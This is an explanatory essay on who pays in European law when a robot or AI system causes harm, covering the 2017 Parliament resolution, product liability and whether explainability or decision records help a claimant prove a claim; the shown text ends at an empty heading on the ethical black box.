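# Who pays when a robot or AI system causes harm: European liability proposals since 2017, and whether explainability helps to prove a claim

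## How a claim for damages works, and why AI makes it hard to prove

Civil liability law lets a person who has suffered harm ask a court to make someone else pay for it. Criminal courts, by contrast, punish offenders, and safety regulators try to prevent accidents. When the two sides have no contract with each other, as when a company's machine runs into a passer-by, lawyers call this area of law tort law.

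A robot cannot be the defendant, because no legal system in Europe treats it as a person. The injured person who asks a court for compensation, called the claimant, must instead sue a human being or a company. This may be the robot's manufacturer, its owner, its user at the time of the harm, or the operator who controls its running and benefits from it. One company can be several of these at once.

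In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for rules on who should pay when a robot causes harm. It asked separately for machines whose decisions people can reconstruct and understand. The two requests are connected because a claimant has to prove certain facts in court, and some of those facts may concern what happened inside the machine.

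### Three routes to compensation

A person who suffers a loss normally bears it, unless there is a good reason to shift it to somebody else. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, 2019), a report for the Commission, reviews the reasons European laws accept. Under fault liability, the defendant pays for having done something objectionable and avoidable. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for having exposed others to a risk that the defendant controlled and profited from, even if the defendant was careful. Under product liability, the manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in the product, even if nobody was careless.

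Suppose a delivery robot swerves on a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. What she has to prove depends on the route she takes.

| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant must prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault liability | Anyone whose carelessness may have played a part | Her damage; what a careful person in the defendant's place would have done; that the defendant fell short of it; that this caused the damage |
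| Strict liability | The person named in the statute, such as a vehicle's keeper | Her damage; that it came from the risk the statute covers |
| Product liability | The manufacturer or importer | Her damage; a defect in the product; that the defect caused the damage |

Strict liability is plainly the easiest for the injured pedestrian, but it exists only where a legislature or the courts have created it, and in 2019 the Expert Group found almost none in Europe for the operation of computers or software. It also does not always remove the need to prove fault or defect. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, a paper from the Commission's research centre, point out that an operator who has paid under strict liability will very likely try to recover the money from the manufacturer or the supplier of the AI component. A company or its insurer,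 rather than the pedestrian, then has to prove fault or defect.

### The "but for" test and the burden of proof

To decide causation, courts commonly start with the "but for" test, in which the judge considers whether the harm would still have happened if the thing the claimant complains of had been put right and everything else had stayed the same. Suppose the robot's operator skipped the morning brake check. If a check would have revealed worn brakes, and sound brakes would have stopped the robot in time, the omission caused the injury. If the brakes were fine and the software never sent a braking command, the operator's carelessness made no difference, and the claim against the operator fails.

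Section 831 of the German Civil Code works this way. An employer is liable for harm done by a worker, but can avoid liability by showing that the loss would have occurred even if the employer had chosen and supervised the worker with due care.

The test has a known weakness when two failures happen together and either alone would have been enough to cause the harm. Removing one leaves the harm in place, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Courts have other rules for this situation, which differ from country to country.

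The burden of proof determines which side loses if a fact is not proved, and it normally lies on the claimant. The standard of proof determines how sure the judge must be. According to the Expert Group, common-law countries such as Ireland require a probability above 50%, while most civil-law systems, and therefore most of continental Europe, traditionally require near certainty or at least a high degree of probability.

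If the pedestrian's losses come to €100,000 and the evidence makes it 60% likely that faulty navigation software caused them, she recovers the full amount in a common-law court but nothing in a court that requires near-certainty. If the probability is 45%, she recovers nothing in either. Some newer approaches award damages in proportion to the probability, though only in some kinds of case. Where they apply, she would receive €60,000 at 60% and €45,000 at 45%.

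Because the result is all or nothing, courts and legislatures have found ways to help claimants meet the standard of proof. The mildest is prima facie evidence. If an outcome is the typical effect of a certain kind of failure, the court may accept that the failure caused it without proof of every step in between. The defendant can defeat the inference by proving a real possibility that something else happened. Courts have also tended, especially in medical cases, to expect evidence from the party who controls it or should control it. The Expert Group thought courts might do the same when a defendant cannot produce log files or can produce only unreadable ones.

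A rebuttable presumption that reverses the burden of proof is stronger. The court treats the fact as proved until the defendant disproves it, and showing that another explanation is possible is no longer enough. Croatian law presumes that damage connected with a dangerous thing came from that thing. Czech law presumes that anyone who causes damage by breaching a legal obligation was negligent. Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia presume fault generally.

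Presumptions matter a great deal for AI because they decide who loses when a question can't be answered. If nobody can find out why the robot swerved, the pedestrian loses under the ordinary burden of proof, and the manufacturer loses if that burden is reversed.

### Most of this law is national

The EU has harmonised manufacturers' liability for defective products and liability in a few special fields, such as breaches of data-protection and competition law. Member states set nearly all the other liability rules, so the outcome of a claim over the same accident can depend on different facts in different countries.

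In Germany, what a claimant must prove depends on which rule the claim relies on. Under section 823 of the *German Civil Code (BGB)*, the classic fault rule, a person who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another's body, health or property must pay for the damage. For cars, the German *Road Traffic Act* (2003) adds two claims that are easier to prove. Under section 7, the vehicle's keeper, roughly the person who runs it on their own account, pays for any injury that occurs during its operation, even if the keeper was not careless, unless an outside event that counts as force majeure caused it. Under section 18, the driver is also liable unless the damage was not the driver's fault, which amounts to a presumption of fault.

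A pedestrian hit by an automated car in Germany can therefore claim from the keeper without learning anything about the software. When the German legislature adapted the Act to automated vehicles, it deliberately left the rule on the keeper's liability unchanged but raised the maximum the keeper owes. Under the Act as amended in July 2021, the maximum for death or injury in one accident is €5 million, or €10 million if a highly or fully automated driving function caused the damage. A claimant with larger losses, or an insurer that wants to recover what it paid, must prove fault or a defect.

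France goes further. The first paragraph of article 1242 of its Civil Code makes people liable for damage done by things in their keeping. A bill before the National Assembly, *Proposition de loi portant abrogation du deuxième alinéa de l'article 1242* (Warsmann, 2025), quotes this paragraph as the law in force. According to course notes from the Université d'Orléans, the courts began in 1896 to read it as a general rule for things of all kinds. Some scholars wanted to limit it to dangerous things, but the judges refused, as Delebecque explains to law students in *La responsabilité du fait des choses*, and the distinction was thought unworkable anyway.

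A French claimant need not show that anyone was careless, but she must identify the thing that hurt her and the person who had it in their keeping, which can be hard. *L'exclusion de la garde commune dans les sports de raquettes* (Scattolin, 2026) reports on a case that France's highest civil court decided on 27 November 2025, in which a squash ball had hit a player in the eye. The appeal court had rejected his claim because he and his partner were joint keepers of the ball. The higher court overturned this decision, holding that the instrument of the damage was the racket, not the ball. Identifying the keeper will also be difficult for a robot whose manufacturer rewrites its software every month. The keeper could be the shop that sends the robot out each morning or the company that controls how it steers.

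The French rule also has exceptions. A person who holds property in which a fire starts is liable to third parties only on proof of fault. Warsmann's bill would abolish that exception, along with the special rule for collapsing buildings, which requires the claimant to prove bad maintenance or a construction defect.

National liability rules differ in other ways too. In 2019 Malta still relied on fault for road accidents in general, Poland did so for collisions, and Italy's traffic rules depended on the involvement of a driver, which makes them hard to apply to a driverless car. Spain gave most tort claimants one year to sue, while other countries gave three to six. A volume edited by Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues, which includes a comparative study begun at the Commission's request, calls the question of how existing tort laws allocate damage done by AI "largely unresolved". To avoid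 this kind of fragmentation, Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, argues for a single European regime of strict liability for high-risk systems that holds one operator liable.

### The old Product Liability Directive

The large exception is product liability. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) sets the rules for manufacturers. A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own law. This one is now called the old Product Liability Directive because a successor replaces it for products marketed after 9 December 2026. It still applies to products marketed earlier.

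The core provision is article 4, which requires the injured person to prove "the damage, the defect and the causal relationship between defect and damage". Ireland, for example, used almost the same words in section 4 of its *Liability For Defective Products Act, 1991*. The claimant has to prove a defect instead of carelessness. Under article 6, a product is defective when it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, taking into account how the manufacturer presented it, what uses one could reasonably foresee and when it went into circulation. A product is not defective merely because the manufacturer later brought out a better version.

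A claimant can seek compensation for death, personal injury, and damage above 500 ECU (the unit of account that preceded the euro) to property for private use. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Her right to compensation lapses ten years after the product's release unless she has already sued.

Once she has proved her three elements, the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving one of the defences in Article 7. Two of these defences matter for AI. The first is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. The second, the development-risk defence, is that scientific and technical knowledge at that time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may exclude the development-risk defence.

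The drafters had in mind a physical thing that leaves the factory finished, such as a lawnmower or a kettle. Article 2 defines a product as any movable, and includes electricity. Whether software counts was still in dispute in 2019, and the answer might differ between software built into a machine and an update that arrives later. A rule that judges the product as it was on the day of its release is also hard to apply to updates.

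### Why learned systems cause trouble

In conventional software, a programmer writes out the steps. Most of what people now call AI uses machine learning. Developers choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples, so nobody writes the rule that the finished system applies.

The first consequence is opacity. Fernández Llorca and colleagues stress that a system remains opaque even to its creators, who have the source code, the trained parameters and the training data. A court can deal with secrecy by ordering a party to disclose logs or technical documents, but such an order does not help if nobody understands the system.

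The Expert Group compares two smoke detectors that fail to sound, one because of flawed wiring that anyone who opens the detector can see, and the other because of a firmware fault that can only be found by carefully analysing the code and how well it suits the hardware. A fault in a learned algorithm that has kept changing with new data would be even harder to find. The cost alone may stop a claim, since the claimant has to pay experts before she can tell whether she is likely to win.

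Learned systems are also unpredictable, even if they do not change after release. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give two main reasons. The training examples may cover some real-world situations poorly, and the output in those situations can be almost anything. The model may also overfit, matching the quirks of its examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Both problems arise because these systems learn statistical associations rather than causes. A vision system that has learned to recognise an object may miss it in new lighting or from an unfamiliar angle. A tiny change in the input can then produce a large change in the output.

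This makes each of the legal elements harder to prove. A developer may say that no careful person could have foreseen the swerve. A manufacturer may say that one odd output from a system that is safe overall is not a defect, a question the Expert Group left open. The "but for" test is also harder to apply. An engineer can correct a faulty line of ordinary code and repeat the events. But if the complaint is that the training data held too few pedestrians in low sun, the right comparison is with a model trained on better data, which usually does not exist. Even a faithful re-run may mislead, because in some designs the output depends on the system's internal state as well as its sensor input, so the same scene can produce a different movement a minute later.

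Learning after sale could, in principle, make a claim even harder to prove. Two robots of the same type, used on different streets, could come to behave so differently that a test of one proved little about the other, and the claimant would struggle to show that the defect existed at release. Fernández Llorca and colleagues nonetheless give such learning less weight than opacity and unpredictability. They expect safety regulators to forbid it wherever it could affect a certified machine's behaviour and injure someone. That expectation seems right for robots and cars. But ordinary updates also change a product after sale, and the claimant may need an expert to find out whether a flaw was original or came with an update, just to know whom to sue.

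An AI system can have many suppliers, which makes it harder to prove who caused the harm. One firm may collect the data, another label it, a third train the model, a fourth build it into a vehicle and a fifth run the fleet. When an automated car hits a tree, the Expert Group notes, the cause may be a poor design, a misreading of correct data, wrong data, a flawed update, or the user's failure to install an update. If a court cannot tell which of several possible causes was decisive, some European systems hold nobody liable. Most hold all the parties who may have caused the harm jointly liable and leave them to settle their shares among themselves.

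### Four things people call transparency

Transparency is a commonly proposed remedy for these problems, but the word covers at least four things, which prove different facts.

Documents on how the developers built the system, such as design files, test results, risk assessments and instructions to users, are the natural evidence of fault, because fault concerns what people did. If the robot's manufacturer never tested it in low sun, the test plan will show that without anyone having to examine the model. In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, a paper on what lawyers need from such systems, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger add that a court may want to know what the user was told before and during operation, since this bears on whether the user should have stepped in.

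A decision record is stored data on what the system sensed, computed and did at a given time. It can show that the camera registered the pedestrian two seconds before the impact and that no braking command followed. That would rule out a dead camera and a brake failure, and counter a defence that she stepped out at the last moment. It would not by itself show why the system did not issue a braking command.

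An explanation of one output is meant to give that reason. For example, it might identify glare on the pavement as the main factor in the software classing a pedestrian as a shadow. One family of methods looks for the smallest change in the input that would have changed the result, which resembles the "but for" test. Buiten and colleagues see promise in the resemblance, but warn that current techniques do not reliably separate causation from correlation. The resemblance is also only partial, because a claimant has to show what would have happened without the defect or carelessness, while this kind of explanation shows how the result would have changed without the glare.

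Understanding the model as a whole means knowing the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs well enough to predict where it will fail. This would be the strongest evidence of a design defect, but it is also the hardest to get for complex learned systems. A court may be able to decide without it. Buiten and colleagues mention that judges may need the failure rate across a whole fleet, and a robot that hits pedestrians five times as often as competing robots looks unsafe even if no one can explain its inner workings.

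Technical terms do not match these distinctions neatly. Fernández Llorca and colleagues use *traceability* for the ability to track a system's processes and data, *interpretability* for a model whose reasoning people can readily follow, and *explainability* both for a system that non-experts can understand and for the methods that make its results understandable. The word "transparency" in a law or contract may mean any of them. Buiten and colleagues conclude that an explanation is useful in court only if it bears on a fact the claimant has to prove. When a robot or an AI system has done harm, the questions are therefore which fact is in dispute and which of the four could prove it.

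## The 2017 resolution: who would pay for harm done by a robot

The European Parliament's request of February 2017 began in its Committee on Legal Affairs. On 20 January 2015 the committee set up a working group on robotics and AI, mainly to draft civil-law rules. The group also included members from the committees on industry, consumer protection and employment. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, who writes the committee's text and sees it through to the vote.

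Her first draft, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), is dated 31 May 2016. The committee's final version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), followed in January. The resolution that the full Parliament adopted on 16 February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is much more cautious about liability than the first draft.

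| Point | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Adopted resolution, February 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as a rule | The Commission should first evaluate strict liability and a "risk management" approach |
| Effect of more autonomy in the robot | Less responsibility for other parties | More responsibility for the robot's "trainer" |
| Compensation fund | Pays where there is no insurance; may also hold the robot's earnings, investments and donations | Pays where there is no insurance |
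| Limited liability for those who pay into the fund | For damage to property only | Kind of damage no longer stated |
| "Electronic persons" | With "specific rights and obligations" | Responsible for making good damage, and only "in the long run" |

Parliament adopted the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Its online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, wrongly gives the result as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Those figures are from the vote on the second part of a single recital, according to the roll calls in the Polish edition of the minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). The difference matters somewhat because a request of this kind needs the votes of more than half of all members, present or not. That meant 376 at the time, so the resolution passed with only 20 votes to spare.

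Delvaux was nevertheless unhappy. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* quotes her complaint about a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate". She objected mainly over jobs, telling reporters that her colleagues had refused to consider possible harm to the labour market (Insurance Journal, 2017). On liability, the adopted text omits one of the committee's proposals, an instrument for consumers to claim collectively from the makers of malfunctioning machines.

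The resolution is not a law, so nobody injured by a robot can rely on it in court. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission may refuse, but EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) noted after the vote that it must then give its reasons. In the resolution, Parliament asked for a directive on the legal questions foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years.

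### Do ordinary rules fail when a robot decides for itself?

Parliament set out its argument in recitals Z to AI, which are among the lettered paragraphs that come before its requests. It defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world without external control or influence. It argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it is a simple tool in the hands of its manufacturer, operator, owner or user. Existing rules cover cases where someone caused the robot's act and could have foreseen and avoided it. Parliament concluded in recital AF that these rules don't suffice where a robot can take autonomous decisions, because they then fail to identify who must pay.

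Recitals AH and AI add that the old Product Liability Directive does not close the gap. Parliament read it as covering only manufacturing defects, and only where the claimant can meet the burden of proof. A robot that learns from its own experience will also behave unpredictably. In a separate vote, members approved recital AF by 547 to 45 with 16 abstentions, a far wider margin than for the resolution as a whole.

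Recital AF's conclusion is nevertheless too broad. Whether anyone could have foreseen the robot's act matters for fault liability, but not where German law makes a car's keeper liable or French law makes people liable for things in their keeping. Parliament acknowledged in recital AD that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Recital AF can therefore be right only where no strict liability exists, which is still a large area that includes nearly all software.

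The description of the old directive is also too narrow. A bad design or a missing warning can make a product defective, just as a manufacturing fault can. The committee commissioned a study on Delvaux's draft, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, from Nevejans (2016), a law lecturer at the Université d'Artois. Nevejans wrote that the directive could apply if the producer said too little about the dangers of an autonomous robot, or if the robot's safety systems were deficient. Nevejans also thought that some harm arising from a robot's new abilities might count as a defect.

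Unpredictability can help a claimant as well as hurt her. A company that sells a household robot that may knock people over because of what it has learned has arguably sold something less safe than people are entitled to expect. The company could answer that the defect arose after the sale, or plead the development-risk defence. Both defences are stronger for a robot that keeps learning than for a product that doesn't learn, such as a kettle.

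Parliament's argument survives mostly as a point about proof. When several people have shaped what a robot does, and the robot has gone on changing, a claimant may be unable to show which of them caused the harm. Nevejans accepted this but rejected the draft's inference that the law needed a way to hold the machine itself responsible. A gap in the law would require the legislature to name a new person who pays, whereas a problem of proof can be addressed by giving claimants presumptions, disclosure orders or better records, without changing who is liable. Parliament's Transport Committee had asked in November 2016 for a regime for autonomous vehicles that dealt with the burden of proof, but the resolution does not include that request.

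### Strict liability or "risk management"

An example makes the practical proposals easier to judge. Suppose a company owns a care robot and leases it to an 82-year-old man, who is the user. One firm manufactured the robot, and another programmed the software that lets it learn a household's habits. Over three months the man praises the robot whenever it gets to the front door quickly, and it comes to move faster and faster when the bell rings. One afternoon it runs into a visitor standing in the hallway. She breaks her wrist, which costs her €60,000 in treatment and lost earnings. Her violin, worth €20,000, is also broken.

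Parliament wanted the visitor to have one protection under any rule the Commission might choose. Under paragraph 52, a future law must not restrict the type or extent of her damages, or the forms of compensation, merely because a "non-human agent" did the harm. This protection excludes property damage, so it covers the wrist but not the violin. Nevejans fully supported this idea. It concerns how much the visitor can recover once somebody is liable, not who is liable.

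In paragraph 53, Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate in depth whether to apply strict liability or the "risk management approach". Under strict liability, the visitor would have to prove only her damage and a causal link between it and the robot's "harmful functioning" (paragraph 54). Her own testimony and a hospital report might be enough. She would not have to find out why the robot had sped up.

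But paragraph 54 does not name the person who pays. If the manufacturer is liable, it pays even for a habit that the robot picked up in the man's hallway. If the programmer is liable, a small software firm with no connection to the household may have to pay the full amount. If the owner is liable, the leasing company pays and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer and the programmer. If the user is liable, a man of 82 pays for software that he cannot inspect or correct. In the recitals of her draft, Delvaux had suggested as a starting point strict liability "based on who is best placed to insure", which in this example would be the manufacturer or the leasing company. Parliament removed that suggestion. Nevejans had warned that even under the draft's strict liability it would still be tricky to decide who is ultimately liable.

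Nevejans also saw a problem with a special rule for smart robots alone. Parliament's proposed definition requires autonomy gained through sensors or exchanged data, at least a minor physical body, behaviour that adapts to the surroundings, and no biological life; the ability to learn is optional. If the visitor's rights depended on whether the care robot met this definition, each side would argue for whichever classification suited it, and the court might need an expert on the machine's abilities before it could decide which law applied. She suggested applying the same provisions to all robots. Her objection is a good one, because strict liability helps claimants largely by sparing them expert evidence. The definition also leaves out software with no body, though Parliament spoke of "robotics and AI" throughout.

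The risk management approach in paragraph 55 focuses on the person who is able to minimise risks and deal with their consequences, rather than the person who acted negligently. In the example, the manufacturer could have built in a speed limit, and the programmer could have prevented the learning software from changing the speed. The leasing company could have tested the robot on its service visits, and the man could have sent it to another room when visitors came. The first two precautions are cheap and protect every household, so a court would probably look to the manufacturer or the programmer. The design file would show that there was no speed limit, so the court could reach that result without an account of what the robot had learned.

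Parliament presented strict liability and risk management as alternatives, but strict liability determines what a claimant must prove, while risk management determines whom she should sue. A legislature can therefore combine them by making the person with the most control strictly liable. The resolution doesn't say whether the claimant must prove that this person failed to reduce the risk when they could have done so. If she must, risk management is hard to distinguish from fault liability.

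### Shares in proportion to training

Parliament also proposed how to divide responsibility among several people. Under paragraph 56, their liability should be proportional to the instructions they actually gave the robot and to its degree of autonomy. The greater its capacity to learn, and the longer its training, the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be. Delvaux's draft had the same rule on training, but said that a greater capacity to learn should reduce the responsibility of the other parties. A manufacturer could then have reduced its liability by giving its robot more autonomy. Parliament corrected this, and added that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

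In the example it isn't clear who the trainer is. The programmer trained the software before the sale. The man then praised the robot for three months without knowing that he was teaching it to charge at visitors. Read literally, paragraph 56 would increase his share of the responsibility with every month he lives with the robot. Parliament seems to have seen a difficulty, since the paragraph warns against confusing skills that come from training with skills that depend strictly on the robot's ability to teach itself. But a skill learned from praise depends on both, and the paragraph has no rule for the self-taught part.

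It is also unclear whether the shares would limit what the visitor can collect from each party or only settle what the four parties owe one another. Suppose a court sets them at 40% for the manufacturer, 30% for the programmer, 20% for the leasing company and 10% for the man, and the programmer is bankrupt. If each party owes her only its own share, the visitor loses €24,000 of her €80,000. If each is liable to her for the full sum, she can collect everything from the manufacturer, which then bears most of the loss from the bankruptcy.

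Of all the options, this one creates the greatest need to examine the robot's inner workings. To separate the man's share of liability from the programmer's, the court would have to know how far his praise changed the robot's behaviour. It could start by comparing records of the praise with records of the robot's speed on each trip to the door. Ideally, an expert would also run a copy of the robot through the same three months without the praise, applying the "but for" test to training. The decision recorders that Parliament separately demanded would help with the records but not with the experiment. Nevejans feared that judges with little knowledge of the technology would struggle to apply the draft's version of the rule, and asked for a simpler one.

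She proposed some simpler rules of her own. When a robot runs on open-source software, the person who programmed the harmful application should be liable. The designer or producer should be liable for harm caused by design or production, and the user or owner for harm that occurs in use or while the robot is still learning. If several customers have rented the same robot in turn and nobody can tell whose teaching caused the damage, the rental company should pay unless the evidence shows otherwise. The last rule is sensible because the victim knows whom to sue even without proof of who caused the damage. The others work less well for an accident like the one in the hallway. That robot did harm in use, while learning, and did so because its design allowed learning to raise its speed, so two of her rules apply and they make different people liable.

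### Insurance, a fund and a register

Parliament's remaining proposals were meant to ensure that there was money to pay victims. In paragraph 59(a), it asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for specific categories of robots, which producers or owners would have to buy, as car owners already do. The annex to the resolution leans towards having the producer buy it. Parliament noted that motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance should take account of every potential responsibility in the chain.

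This could be a large improvement for the visitor. If one policy covers the manufacturer, the programmer, the leasing company and the man, she can claim from a single insurer, whichever of them was at fault. The insurer can investigate fault later, with better experts than she could afford, or decide that an investigation isn't worth the cost. Who buys the policy makes less difference than it seems, because a manufacturer will add the premium to its price and a leasing company will add it to its monthly fee.

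But liability insurance pays only when an insured person is liable. If the visitor has to prove fault or a defect and cannot, the insurer owes her nothing, however many people the policy covers. Compulsory insurance would solve her problem of proof only if it were combined with strict liability, or if the policy paid for any injury the robot caused, regardless of blame. Parliament did not say which it had in mind. This is the weakest point in the insurance proposal, and the comparison with cars makes it easy to miss, because motor insurance in Germany serves accident victims well in large part because the keeper of the vehicle is already strictly liable.

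A compensation fund would pay where no insurance exists, for example if the leasing company had let its policy lapse. Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether there should be one general fund or one for each category of robot, and whether contributors should pay once, when a robot goes on sale, or regularly during its life. Suppose one robot in 10,000 causes an uninsured loss of €80,000 each year. The fund then needs €8 per robot per year, or €80 at the time of sale for a robot that lasts ten years. A single payment is easy to collect, but it gives manufacturers less reason to avoid dangerous updates, because they pay nothing extra for robots already sold. Regular payments can rise with the number of accidents, but someone has to keep collecting them from owners.

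Under paragraph 59(c), a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a fund or jointly bought insurance could have limited liability. In Delvaux's draft, the limit applied only to damage to property. If the fund's limit for property were €5,000, the visitor would recover the full €60,000 for her wrist but only €5,000 for a €20,000 violin. The adopted version omits the restriction to property, but it probably means the same when read with paragraph 52 and a later reference to the fund's limits "in case of damage to property".

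A limit on liability lets a small firm work out its worst case before it enters the market. But someone else, here the owner of the violin, bears the rest of the loss, and a manufacturer that pays no more than a fixed sum has less reason to prevent larger losses. That may be tolerable for a broken violin, but it is harder to accept if a robot sets fire to the visitor's house.

Registration is the most modest of the proposals and perhaps the most useful. Each robot would carry an individual number, much like a number plate, linked to an EU-wide register. Anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the limits on liability for property damage, and the names and functions of the contributors. Part of Parliament's complaint in recital AF was that existing rules fail to identify who must pay. If the only problem is that the victim doesn't know whose robot hit her, a register would solve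 it without any change to liability law, though it wouldn't show what had gone wrong.

### The "electronic person"

The last of the six options Parliament listed for an impact assessment, paragraph 59(f), drew far more attention than the others. In it, Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating, "in the long run", a specific legal status for robots, so that at least the most sophisticated could be electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they cause. Parliament did not ask the Commission to propose this status, and paragraph 56 placed responsibility with humans for the time being.

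The case for the idea is practical. Companies are not human, yet the law lets them own property, owe money and be sued, because this is convenient for everyone who deals with them. An autonomous robot could have the same standing. The visitor would sue the robot under its registration number instead of choosing between four human or corporate defendants. The robot would need money to pay the judgment, and under Delvaux's draft this could have come from a compensation fund that received payments for the robot's services. Part of the monthly lease fee, for example, could have built up a reserve against accidents. The robot would not need to be conscious, and Delvaux told Parliament in the debate on 15 February that there was no question of treating robots as human beings.

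Nevejans rejected the idea as unhelpful and inappropriate. Her main argument was against comparing an electronic person to a company, which can act in law only because human beings act for it. If a human being also acts for the electronic person, the new status achieves nothing, since the law could deal with that human directly. If nobody does, the law would be treating a machine without consciousness or will as an independent legal actor, which she thought impossible then and for a long time to come. She added that insurance, perhaps with a fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

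She also feared that the status might bring rights, and asked whether an agricultural robot could demand leave or a care robot a salary. She saw a threat to Europe's humanist foundations too, because treating a tool as a person in law might eventually demote people to the rank of machines.

Kaja Kallas, an Estonian Liberal who wrote the industry committee's opinion, raised a different objection in the same debate. She argued that people could not be active and empowered users of robots if the law shifted all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers whenever something went wrong. Her objection applied to strict liability as well as electronic personality.

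In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law and ethics, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter against the proposal. They thought it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and they disputed its premise that nobody could prove liability for damage by a self-learning machine. They also thought that neither a human's legal status nor a company's would suit a robot.

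The objection about rights is the easiest to answer. Delvaux's draft referred to "specific rights and obligations", but the adopted text mentions only the duty to make good damage, and a legislature can make an entity capable of owing money without giving it employment rights. The worry about human dignity depends a good deal on the word "person". Calling the same arrangement a separate pool of assets attached to a machine would alarm far fewer people.

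The argument that the status is pointless is much harder to answer. An electronic person can pay only what others have put into its fund or insurance, and if that money exists, the law can let the visitor claim it directly. Parliament strengthened this argument when it struck out the robot's earnings, investments and donations but kept the electronic person, which then had a duty to pay and no income of its own. The status also adds a risk that a fund alone does not, because if the visitor could sue only the robot and its fund was too small, the visitor could not recover the rest from the manufacturer, the programmer or the leasing company.

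Electronic personhood would not make the case easier to prove either. The court would still have to decide when an electronic person is liable. If the test is fault, someone has to show what a careful robot would have done in that hallway and why this one acted differently, which is at least as hard as proving a defect. If the robot is strictly liable, the visitor has an easy case, but her case against a strictly liable leasing company would be just as easy.

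### The Commission's answer

The Commission first replied in the debate the day before the vote. According to the Parliament Magazine's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, called the report crucial and agreed that innovators, investors and consumers needed legal certainty about liability. He also agreed that the complexity of digital technologies made it particularly hard to determine who was liable and to what extent.

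But Moedas did not promise a law on civil liability for robots. He said that EU legislation already applied to them, and mentioned the rules on machinery and general product safety. The Commission had begun consulting on liability for autonomous systems in January 2017, as part of its plans for a European data economy, and was evaluating the old Product Liability Directive with new technologies in mind. Moedas wanted testing and experience, including cross-border trials of automated driving, to come before a suitable legal framework.

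The Commission never proposed the directive on robotics that Parliament had requested. In 2022 it proposed legislation that left out the fund, the register and the electronic person, and focused on what claimants have to prove.

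## The 2017 demand for robot recorders and understandable decisions

In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament made its requests about inspection under the heading "Ethical principles", separately from its liability proposals, which come much later. In paragraph 12, Parliament held that it should always be possible to give the rationale behind any AI-aided decision that can substantively affect people's lives. It also held that an AI system's computations must always be reducible to a form humans can understand, and that advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records data on every transaction, "including the logic that contributed to its decisions".

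The most useful request for a claimant is in the annex, where Parliament asked for access to source code, input data and construction details "when needed" to investigate accidents and damage caused by smart robots. This request and paragraph 12 together touch on all four kinds of transparency: documents, a decision record, an explanation of one output and an understanding of the whole model. But Parliament did not specify who would get access, who would decide when it was needed, or what would happen to a manufacturer that refused. The visitor hit by the care robot could not tell whether she, a court's expert or only a public authority would be allowed to read the code.

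For vital medical devices such as robotic prostheses, Parliament suggested in paragraph 38 that manufacturers deposit full design instructions, including source code, with independent bodies, much as publishers deposit books with a national library. This would keep repairs and updates available after a supplier stopped providing them. A deposited copy would also be good evidence, because the manufacturer could not lose or alter it after an accident.

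The annex also contains a model licence under which designers should make sure that people can reconstruct and trace a robot's decision steps. Designers should develop tracing tools while they design the robot, to help explain its behaviour, "even if limited", to experts, operators and users. Accepting limited explanations is hard to reconcile with the "always" in paragraph 12, but it is more realistic. The list omits injured bystanders, though an expert witness could presumably use the tools on their behalf.

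The same annex contains a voluntary code for engineers that could lead to the loss of evidence. Under its privacy clause, designers comply with any request to destroy related data, and Parliament made no exception for data that a court might need. If the man who uses the care robot made such a request the day after the accident, the record might be gone before the visitor found a lawyer.

### Which liability rules need this evidence

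Parliament did not say in the resolution how a recorder or an explanation would help anyone prove a claim. It gave claimants no right to the recorder's data and attached no consequence to a missing record, such as a presumption against the manufacturer. The link between recorders or explanations and proof has to come from the liability proposals, which differ greatly in how much inspection they require.

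Under strict liability, the visitor needs the robot's data only if someone disputes that the robot caused her injury, for instance if the leasing company says she tripped over a rug. Readings from the motors and touch sensors could then settle the dispute. The risk management approach depends mainly on design documents, and she wouldn't need even those if insurance paid for every injury.

However, a court cannot apply paragraph 56, which sets liability in proportion to training, without evidence from inside the robot. To determine how much the old man's praise had changed the robot, an expert would need a log of that praise and copies of the trained software saved before and after the three months.

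The annex may not cover those copies. A learning system's source code can stay the same while the system learns, because training adjusts a large set of numbers instead. Unless "construction details" includes those numbers, a manufacturer could hand over everything on Parliament's list and the expert still could not run the robot as it was when it was delivered.

### The ethical black box

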